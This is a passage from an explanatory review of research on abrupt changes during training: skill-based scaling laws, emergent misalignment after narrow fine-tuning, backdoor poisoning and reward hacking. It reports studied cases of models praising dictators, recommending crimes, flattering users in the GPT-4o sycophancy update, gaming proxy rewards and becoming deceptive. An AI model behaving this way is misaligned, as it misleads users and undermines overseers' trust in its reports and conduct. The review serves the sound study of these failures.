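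Michaud and colleagues get a scaling law by relating the number of skills learned to the size of the model or dataset. If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the number of skills is proportional to model size, and the loss falls with exponent α. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, a skill half as common needs twice as much data. The number of skills then grows as the dataset size to the power 1/(α+1), and the loss falls with exponent α/(α+1). With α = 1, a hundred times as much data lets the network learn ten times as many skills and cuts the remaining loss to a tenth.

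Michaud and colleagues propose using this theory to forecast when a model will learn a skill, by estimating how often the skill would help to predict the training text. The theory also offers a reason why some test scores jump and others climb gradually. Scores should jump on a test that depends on one skill, or on several of similar frequency, and climb gradually on a test that draws on skills of very different frequencies.

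Even on the puzzles, frequency predicted the order of learning better than its timing. A puzzle ten times rarer should have taken ten times as many training steps to learn, but took only about six and a half times as many. Forecasting a dangerous ability would also require knowing which skills it needs and how often they help with ordinary text, and nobody has a reliable way to determine either.

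The experiment shows only that the mechanism can produce a smooth curve when the data has the right structure, because Michaud and colleagues built the separate puzzles and their frequencies into the data. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) points out that their derivation also lacked a link to how networks train. It uses a simplified model to supply that link for the same kind of puzzle, and arrives at the same exponents, α and α/(α+1).

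### Looking for separate skills in language models

Michaud and colleagues next measured the loss on about 10 million individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. The loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They interpret the first kind of token as depending on one skill and the second as depending on many. But they had only one training run per size, and they acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be due to differences between random seeds.

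They also tried to identify the skills by grouping tokens with similar gradients. A token's gradient measures how a small change to each weight would alter the loss on that token, so two tokens should have similar gradients if the model uses the same internal mechanism for both. They used 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted correctly and with confidence, leaving out many that it could have copied from earlier in the text. Many of the resulting groups made sense. One consisted of continuations of numbered sequences.

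If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow a power law that matches the scaling law. The Pythia models' loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, so the group sizes should fall with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24. Michaud and colleagues count this as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, but it is a weak test, since the same method gave about 1.1 on the puzzle dataset, where the true exponent was 1.4. The groups also come from a finished model, so they are not evidence that the model learned any of these skills suddenly.

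Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked at training itself. Their method, POLCA, divides up the loss in two ways at once, by token and by direction of movement in the space of weights. It has three steps:

1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, and keep those along which the average loss falls over the whole run.
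2. For each token, estimate how much of the change in its loss between two checkpoints came from the movement of the weights along each direction.
3. For each direction, group the tokens whose estimated losses rise and fall at the same times.

They first trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position (units, tens and so on), but did not separate the digits that required carrying a 1. In the best group for carrying, only 51 per cent of the digits involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best POLCA group. In about 36 per cent of the POLCA groups, the sharpest bend in the curve came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. None of the groups based on ordinary loss had a bend that late.

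They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Using POLCA, they found groups of tokens that share a grammatical role, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along particular directions, the loss on some of these groups changed suddenly while the overall loss was smooth.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) is only partly right to cite this study as showing that splitting the loss by groups of examples reveals breakthroughs hidden in the average. Except very early in training, the loss on each Wikipedia group was smooth too, so the model's predictions for those tokens did not suddenly get better. The sudden changes appeared only after Kangaslahti and colleagues had also split the loss by direction. The 36 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because every curve has a sharpest bend and the count sets no minimum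 sharpness. POLCA is good evidence that the total curve hides distinct events in training, but weaker evidence that abilities arrive suddenly.

### Grammar, a drop large enough to see

A skill that helps with a large share of predictions should cause a visible drop in the loss, as induction heads do. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found another example in BERT, a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In three runs with different seeds, the loss fell steeply between about step 20,000 and step 30,000.

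The drop had two stages. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. Then the model rapidly improved at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures, so the scoring rule did not create them.

To test whether the grammar ability depended on these heads, they added a penalty to the loss for attention between grammatically connected words. Models trained with this penalty never developed the ability. Comparing finished models would have missed the connection, because the strength of the attention pattern did not correlate with ability across seeds.

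The penalty also made the loss drop earlier than usual, at around step 6,000, which the theory of independent skills does not predict. This suggests that some skills compete, and that the models had found a strategy that the grammatical one normally crowds out. Applying the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps gave a better model at step 100,000 than never applying it, although the advantage was no longer significant after further training.

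### Order and dependence

Other skills depend on one another. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together. One simple task is to turn "run" into "running", and one composite task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING". They tracked performance on these tasks throughout the training of open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

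In 54 of 76 comparisons, models learned the composite task no earlier than either of its components. In 19 they learned it before one component, and in three before both. These results mostly support a hierarchy of skills, which Michaud and colleagues had suggested might be more realistic than independent skills. The exceptions could mean that models sometimes solve a composite task in another way, or that the tests of the simple tasks were harder than they seemed.

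The order in which tasks appeared was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 between two models of the same size, one of which was trained on a mixture with much more code. This is somewhat surprising if frequency alone sets the order, because many skills must be needed more often in one mixture than in the other. However, the agreement was much weaker when Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned at a fraction of each model's own best score instead of at a fixed accuracy. Tasks that a model never learned also shared last place in its ranking, which may raise the correlation.

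In Baherwani and colleagues' linear maps, by contrast, the order of learning changed with the seed. Every row mattered equally often, so differences in frequency could not set the order. Frequency and prerequisites may set a rough order of learning, and chance may determine the rest.

Liu and colleagues could also predict a composite task's learning curve quite well from the learning curves of other tasks with similar internal representations in the model. But they measured these representations on prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the method cannot be used to warn of an ability the model does not yet have.

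The assumption that skills are discrete, which Michaud and colleagues call probably their riskiest, is harder to test because almost any loss curve is consistent with it. They can attribute a sudden drop in the loss on a token to one skill and a gradual drop to many. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation of the gradual drops, which are the majority.

### Smooth loss without separate skills

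Several mechanisms other than hidden jumps produce a power law in the loss, so a power law alone is not evidence of such jumps. Some of these mechanisms assume a power law in the data but no discrete skills. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) studied a model that predicts each token from the one before it and is too narrow to represent every token separately. This limit, combined with the very uneven frequencies of words, is enough to make the loss follow a power law in the model's width. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on ordinary text.

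*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts how fast the loss should fall with more data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how much the uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The prediction uses no fitted parameters, and it matched the results of small language models trained on two datasets. This is a more demanding test than the theory of discrete skills has passed on real text.

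Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the data needs no power law at all. They divide the reducible loss into three parts:

loss - L0 = A/t^(1/3) + B/m + D/l

Here t is training time weighted by the learning rate, m is the model's width, l is its number of layers, and A, B and D are constants. The first part comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become more confident, softmax responds less to further changes in the scores, so each update improves the predictions less. The second part comes from interference between concepts, because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The third part shrinks as layers are added, because the layers make similar corrections and the errors in those corrections average out.

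When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary in four Pythia models, they got values from 0.31 to 0.37, close to the predicted third. The Pythia evidence on width and depth is less conclusive, and they present their scheme as a hypothesis that needs more testing. The scheme implies that, for models of the best shape, loss falls as a power of model size with an exponent of one third. If that exponent were right for Michaud and colleagues' theory, their groups of tokens should have followed a power law with exponent 1.33 instead of 1.08. The measured exponent of 1.24 is compatible with both.

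These accounts may apply to different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the statistics of the data set the exponent early on, while predictions are still vague, and that softmax sets it once predictions become confident. Both mechanisms are compatible with individual skills arriving either suddenly or gradually. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still uses the theory of discrete skills to motivate a formula for how model size and the amount of unique text jointly limit the loss. The formula can be useful for planning a training run even if skills turn out to develop gradually.

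## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's conduct broadly

The sudden changes described so far are mostly in what models can do, but a model's dispositions can also change quickly. In the best-known case, this took only a short fine-tuning run. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

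### The same code with a different purpose

In each training example, a user asked for help with a Python program and the reply contained vulnerable code. Betley and colleagues then asked the trained model open questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude garbled text, at least 50 for coherence.

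The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a set of eight questions, but only 6 per cent on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting, but had registered the 48 in advance. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how far the behaviour had spread.

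Betley and colleagues also trained models on control datasets. Training on secure code did not produce broad misalignment. Training on vulnerable code mostly did not either when the user asked for it as material for a security course. The replies in that dataset were nearly identical to the original insecure ones, so flawed code alone cannot be the cause. The stated purpose differs by only a few words, but it changes what every example implies about whoever wrote the reply.

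This contrast may not hold in smaller models. Nadaf used the same two datasets to train Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5 to 8.0 per cent. Nadaf also calculated how the first training update would affect the probability of misaligned answers. The insecure code had the larger effect, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect both datasets shared.

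### Which models and which data

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Because any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. The models completed 240 unfinished sentences, and a judge model rated the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker ended the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

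GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so with both random seeds tested. Three others did so with one seed but not the other, so a developer who trained them once could have either seen the misalignment or missed it. Larger models tended to be affected more, with a correlation of 0.67, and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters.

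That figure is not a general minimum size for emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. Part of the difference may come from the test, since medical advice bears directly on its questions about harm and safety. But other researchers using other questions have also found strong effects in smaller models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent.

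Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also produced the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice, which makes it harder to catch bad training data by reading through it.

### When it appears during training

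Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints about every five updates, with 128 examples per update. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the copy trained on insecure code stayed about as aligned as the copy trained on secure code until update 8, then became sharply worse. By update 8 it had learned 93 per cent of the narrow task of writing insecure code. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the last checkpoint without a significant difference in alignment came between updates 8 and 36, out of about 40. By then the models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the task. Betley and colleagues had already drawn an analogy with grokking, in which broader learning also follows narrower learning.

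Schreiber and Goldstein compared average ratings, so the drop in DeepSeek-V3.1 does not depend on a cutoff between aligned and misaligned answers. The late onset is less certain, because an earlier decline might have been too small to be statistically significant. The order in which task learning and misalignment occur also depends on the data. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared when the models had learned only 39 per cent of the task on average, and stopping early enough to avoid it always reduced task performance by more than a tenth.

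A developer who monitors only one kind of misconduct may miss another. Schreiber and Goldstein separately tested whether the models repeated common falsehoods. Truthfulness, general alignment or both deteriorated in 15 of the runs with insecure code, but both deteriorated in only five of those.

The learning rate also matters. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give access to intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default. The gap between the secure and insecure copies shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points, and the model kept almost all its performance on the narrow task. Because they tried only one reduced rate, the result does not show whether misalignment grows gradually with the learning rate or appears only above some threshold.

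### A single direction in the weights

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues produced misalignment with an extremely small change to a model. They used a rank-1 adapter, a small add-on that changes the output of one weight matrix along a single direction while the original weights stay frozen:

output = W·x + s·(a·x)·b

Here W is the original matrix, x is its input, a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter adds b to the output in proportion to how strongly x points along a.

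With so few numbers to follow, researchers can watch the direction change during training. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, reports that Turner and colleagues found the adapter learned the misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps, across model families and sizes. Truong describes the matching change in behaviour as a change in how misalignment scales, meaning how the answers respond when s is increased. This is weaker evidence than a jump in the model's answers at its normal setting.

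In an invented example, a model's score for a harmful answer is 6 below its score for a harmless one, and the adapter raises it by 1. By the formula 1/(1 + e^(-d)), the probability of the harmful answer rises only from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent, which a test with a few hundred answers could easily miss. If the experimenters make s five times as large, the adapter raises the score by 5 and the probability rises to 27 per cent. Amplifying the adapter can therefore reveal a direction that has little visible effect at normal strength.

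Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, compared when a model's behaviour changed with when the gradient norm peaked during training. The gradient norm measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the weights. To track behaviour, they used order parameters, a term from physics for quantities that distinguish one phase from another, as magnetisation distinguishes a magnet from unmagnetised iron. Their order parameters are plain-English descriptions of a model's answers, such as how aligned they are. Truong reports that behaviour changed substantially later than the peak in the gradient norm.

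Summaries of the study differ on the order of the behavioural changes. Truong describes the order parameters as changing at the same time, while Schreiber and Goldstein report that alignment deteriorated last, after style and persona had changed, and accounted for only about 3 per cent of the total behavioural change. If so, much of what fine-tuning changes has little to do with misconduct, and a peak in the gradient norm would be a poor warning of it without other evidence of what the model was learning.

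In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the internal transition. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, using both a rank-1 adapter and a larger one. To detect turns, they measured the angle at each step between the lines from the adapter's current position to its positions five steps earlier and five steps later. The cosine of this angle is -1 if the adapter is moving straight ahead and +1 if it has doubled back.

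During the first round of risky advice, this measure spiked at around step 200. The spike did not recur in later rounds, and its timing did not match the change in the model's answers. The measure rose and fell throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Rao and colleagues conclude that the transition is not a reproducible sign of misalignment.

This is good evidence against using such a spike as an alarm, but weaker evidence against the original finding. Only the first round resembles Turner and colleagues' experiment, and a spike did appear there. An adapter that has already learned the misaligned direction might return to it without another sharp turn. The behavioural scores that Rao and colleagues cite for the comparison also appear to come from the larger adapter, whereas the spike occurred in the rank-1 adapter.

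### A character the model already knew

Researchers have proposed that emergent misalignment spreads across subjects because fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned from its initial training text. Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 2.1 million features, they started with the thousand whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, and strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o to see whether its answers changed.

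The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, labelled the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other influential features relate to sarcasm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results in four models, where fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get round a model's restrictions.

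Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the bad training answers more probable, and that the same character then influences answers on every other subject. This would also explain why the stated purpose matters, since a helpful teacher might well write flawed code for a security course.

The explanation fits two of their other experiments. In one, a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect cannot simply be a loss of safety training. In the other, they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for bad answers. Misalignment increased as training progressed, even though a reward contains far less information than a written example. Some of these models' written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona.

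Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning by running the same text through the unmodified Qwen model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity therefore reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to define a small set of internal directions.

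Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Adding them to the original model at five increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent of the time. The persona can therefore get a good deal stronger before the answers change much.

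The figures from the removal experiment are harder to interpret than they look, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. The intervention may have prevented it from playing any bad character, including the narrow one in the training data. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning eliminated about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the model may help sustain it.

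### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in the training data, keeping the total at 6,000. They did this for insecure code and for subtly wrong health advice, then measured both the models' answers and the activity of the toxic-persona feature:

| Training data | Share of bad examples at which the internal signal rises | Share at which misaligned answers appear |
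|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% (300 examples) | 75% (4,500 examples) |
| Health advice | 5% (300 examples) | 25% (1,500 examples) |

With 5 per cent bad data, the internal signal appeared, but the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 test questions. Misaligned answers required 25 per cent bad data for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

Part of this gap may come from how the two quantities are measured. The internal signal is an average that can register small changes, while an answer counts as misaligned only if its rating passes a cutoff. A score of zero may therefore hide a low rate of misconduct, just as it may hide a low success rate in the arithmetic tests. Nadaf found another problem with cutoffs. The judge model in that study gave only about ten different alignment scores, so the reported rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. Nadaf therefore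 relied mainly on a continuous measure, the difference between the log-probabilities of prepared misaligned and aligned answers.

The thresholds in the table are specific to these datasets and tests. Wang and colleagues warn that 25 per cent is not a lower bound, because much smaller shares of bad data have changed models' behaviour in data-poisoning studies. The number of bad examples may matter more than their share. Truong describes an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, activated by a trigger, in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on far more clean text. Wang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of bad examples from the effect of their share.

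It is also unclear how well the toxic-persona signal would work as an alarm. The researchers identified the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned. They then compared finished models trained on different mixtures, so the experiment does not show that the signal would give early warning during a single training run. If a developer's data never went above 5 per cent bad data, a signal at that level might look like a false alarm. In its favour, the feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

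Other methods monitor training directly. Barez and colleagues describe persona vectors, internal directions associated with traits such as malice or flattery. Movement along these directions during fine-tuning correlates strongly with changes in the traits, and researchers can also use the vectors to screen examples before training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a method that compares changes in the weights with a known misaligned direction, but the evidence for it comes only from models with 7 billion parameters. Both methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

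### The cure that depended on answer length

Wang and colleagues found that a small amount of good data could reverse emergent misalignment. They took a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1 per cent. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5 per cent, although some kinds of misbehaviour remained above their original levels after 180 updates.

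Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery. A first round of training on risky financial advice greatly increased misaligned answers, and training on just 40 examples of safe advice removed most of the increase. A second round of risky advice did not make the model misaligned again, so the safe examples seemed to have given it lasting protection.

They then noticed that the safe answers in their training data were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and a second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

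This is a good reason to repeat Wang and colleagues' experiment with answers of equal length, though it does not refute the recovery they found, which involved a different model and different data. Rao and colleagues used one base model and mainly one dataset, though they report similar trends with bad medical advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment themselves and do not deny that it exists. Their tests showed that it differs from an ordinary failure to refuse, because the models gave harmful answers to harmless questions without becoming much more willing to comply with harmful requests. A developer who tested only for such compliance could miss the change.

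## Reward hacking: small changes in reward or model that switch the strategy learned

In the fine-tuning experiments, emergent misalignment began with bad examples that researchers put in the training data. Reinforcement learning can produce misconduct without such examples, because the model learns from its own answers. If the reward does not fully capture what the designers want, the model may learn to earn a high score in a way they did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. They call the designers' actual goal the true reward, and the measurable substitute used in training the proxy reward.

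Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early systematic study of when reward hacking happens. They trained small networks, not language models, in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to Covid, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these tasks, trained agents of different sizes on each, and also scored them on the true reward. On five of the nine proxies, larger agents scored lower on the true reward. On four of those five, the drop was sharp and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively.

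In one traffic simulation, cars from a slip road had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents merged their cars, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. For example, if nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join, and merging slows all ten to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the tenth car stays stopped and the others travel at 30, the average is 27. Stopping the car therefore earns a higher reward, even though that car never completes its journey.

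The proxy and the true reward were negatively correlated in this example, but in most cases hacking appeared even though they were positively correlated. A good correlation in early tests is therefore weak protection against hacking.

In the diabetes simulation, however, the true reward fell as agents grew, without a sharp transition. The sharp declines also involved larger changes than they may seem to, because Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Agents of intermediate size might have shown a mixture of behaviours.

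### When the scores of two strategies cross

An agent can move gradually from one strategy to another only if the strategies in between also score well. A car that creeps onto the highway holds up everyone behind it, so average speed is lower than if the car merged properly or stayed on the slip road. The best strategy therefore changes abruptly between merging and staying when one's score overtakes the other's.

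Suppose that an agent with skill s can earn a proxy score of 50 + 2s with the intended strategy and 40 + 5s with an exploit. The intended strategy's true score equals its proxy score, while the exploit's true score is always 10:

| Skill | Proxy score of intended strategy | Proxy score of exploit | Better strategy by proxy | Its true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 55 | intended | 56 |
| 4 | 58 | 60 | exploit | 10 |

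The best available proxy score rises from 56 to 60, which looks like ordinary progress, while the true score falls from 56 to 10. A small change in the reward can have the same effect. If a marking error gives the exploit 1.5 extra points, the agent with skill 3 should switch to the exploit too.

The crossing does not fully explain what Pan and colleagues saw, because the proxy reward rose rapidly at their transitions but rises steadily in this example. One possible reason for the rapid rise is that the exploit would already have earned smaller agents a much higher proxy reward, but they could not find it or carry it out.

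Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves a general version of the argument. If no reward changes by more than a small amount ε, the value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 - γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The values therefore change smoothly, but when two actions tie for the best value, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can switch which one is best.

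The jump disappears if training also rewards the agent for keeping its choices random, a technique called entropy regularisation. With two strategies, the probability of choosing the exploit is then 1/(1 + e^(-d/τ)), where d is the exploit's score minus the intended strategy's and τ is the weight on randomness. As d rises from -1 to 2 in the table, the probability rises from almost zero to almost 100 per cent with τ = 0.1, from 27 to 88 per cent with τ = 1, and only from 48 to 55 per cent with τ = 10. The drawback of τ = 10 is that the agent chooses the exploit nearly half the time even when the exploit scores worse.

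These results describe an agent that has fully optimised its reward. A real training run stops after a limited number of updates and may never reach the best strategy. Xu's proof therefore shows where behaviour can be very sensitive to the reward, but not how quickly a particular model will switch strategies.

### Small changes that add up

Developers often combine several reward signals, so changes that each look harmless can together shift the balance between those signals. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

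OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

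An invented example shows how separate tests can miss such an effect. Suppose a model's score for a flattering answer starts 4 below its score for a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering score by 1.5. If the probability of flattery is 1/(1 + e^(-d)), where d is the flattering score minus the candid score, the model flatters 1.8 per cent of the time at first and 7.6 per cent after any single change. Adding up the three separate effects would suggest about 19 per cent for the combination. The formula gives 62 per cent, because the three changes together raise the flattering score above the candid one.

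OpenAI reported no measurements of sycophancy for the separate changes, so its account does not show whether there was a threshold like this one or the effects simply added up. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive reactions.

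Those reactions were poor evidence on this point because OpenAI's trials with users rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a model trained on such ratings will also do well in the trials.

### How an exploit spreads during training

A switch in strategy can take many training steps even if it looks abrupt when one compares finished models. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes experiments in which researchers planted an arbitrary exploit and watched it spread. They asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts that followed rules such as using no commas. Without telling the model, they also rewarded it for using the word "silver".

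The share of texts containing the word stayed near zero at first, then rose to about half in roughly 20 of the 100 training steps. As more texts contained the word, training had more examples of it to reinforce, which made the word more common still. The same happened in Sun and colleagues' programming puzzles.

In another experiment, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the researchers rewarded a different word in each run:

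| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.8% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.6% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent when the run ended. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits take longer to spread but are not safe. The delay makes sense because, at a batch size of 128, a word with a rate of 0.16 per cent appears about once in five batches, and training can reinforce it only when it appears. The exact relation between rarity and delay is uncertain because the three lowest rates are very imprecise. They correspond to three, two and one occurrences in 640 stories.

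The speed at which the model learned the hack also depended on whether it could earn reward by doing the task as intended. When it received credit for each of seven writing rules it followed, it could keep improving at the task, and "silver" took 77 steps to appear in half the texts. The word took 38 steps when the model received credit only for following all seven rules at once, which it almost never managed. A stricter reward can therefore encourage hacking if the model is very unlikely to earn it honestly.

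Adding one sentence telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours also brought the take-off forward, from step 64 to step 41. In a model with 3 billion parameters, it moved from step 66 to step 53. The researchers suggest that mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not". These figures appear to come from single runs, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

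### From hacking to wider misconduct

A model that learns to hack its reward may also start to misbehave elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave models knowledge of some exploits, either in the prompt or through further training on artificial documents, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the exploits worked. Models that learned to hack also behaved badly in unrelated tests.

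Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly, because Anthropic's models and training tasks are not public. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the prompt described the exploits but asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most of the training settings tried. When the models knew of the exploits only from documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but both GPT-OSS models did not.

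Misalignment was much less consistent than hacking. In the Olmo runs based on documents, the average misalignment score across six tests ranged from 5.7 to 12.8 per cent. Most of the increase came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which two runs of the 7-billion-parameter model with different random seeds scored 65 and 39 per cent.

Hacking was probably not the only cause of the misalignment. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. The 7-billion-parameter model also became slightly more misaligned in a comparison run where the exploits were disabled. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested only one checkpoint, just after hacking had peaked, so their results provide little evidence on whether misalignment rises at the same time as hacking or later.

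They also tested whether one sentence in the training prompt could change the outcome, as the stated purpose did for insecure code. In six runs of the 7-billion-parameter model, they varied only the end of the prompt. One version asked the model to hack, another said hacking was acceptable, and another called it misaligned. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest when the prompt asked it to. The wording had some effect on misalignment, but the pattern was less clear than Anthropic had reported.

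Other evidence suggests that hacking can stay fairly contained. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned exploits suited to particular contexts and sometimes found new ones, but did not become broadly misaligned. Similarly, the cheating model that Wang and colleagues tested was more deceptive but scored zero on their main misalignment test. Learning to hack therefore does not reliably change how a model behaves in general, so developers need to test for hacking and broader misalignment separately.

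### Forecasting when hacking will take over

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict before training when a model would start hacking its reward. They defined this onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers hack the reward. They used data from 325 runs in which Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters learned to solve programming problems that had a known loophole.

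A model's hacking rate before training was not enough to predict the onset of hacking. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point. This does not necessarily conflict with Prime Intellect's finding that rarer exploits spread later, because only the rewarded word changed in the forest stories. Deng and colleagues also varied the model, the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem, and even runs with identical settings differed in timing.

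Their simulator leaves out the network itself and tracks only how likely each kind of answer is:

1. For each problem, estimate how often the untrained model gives a correct answer, a hack or something else.
2. Draw simulated answers with these probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities by a rule fitted to a few real training runs. In this rule, rewarding a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others.
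4. Repeat to the end of training, and run the whole simulation many times to get a range of onset times.

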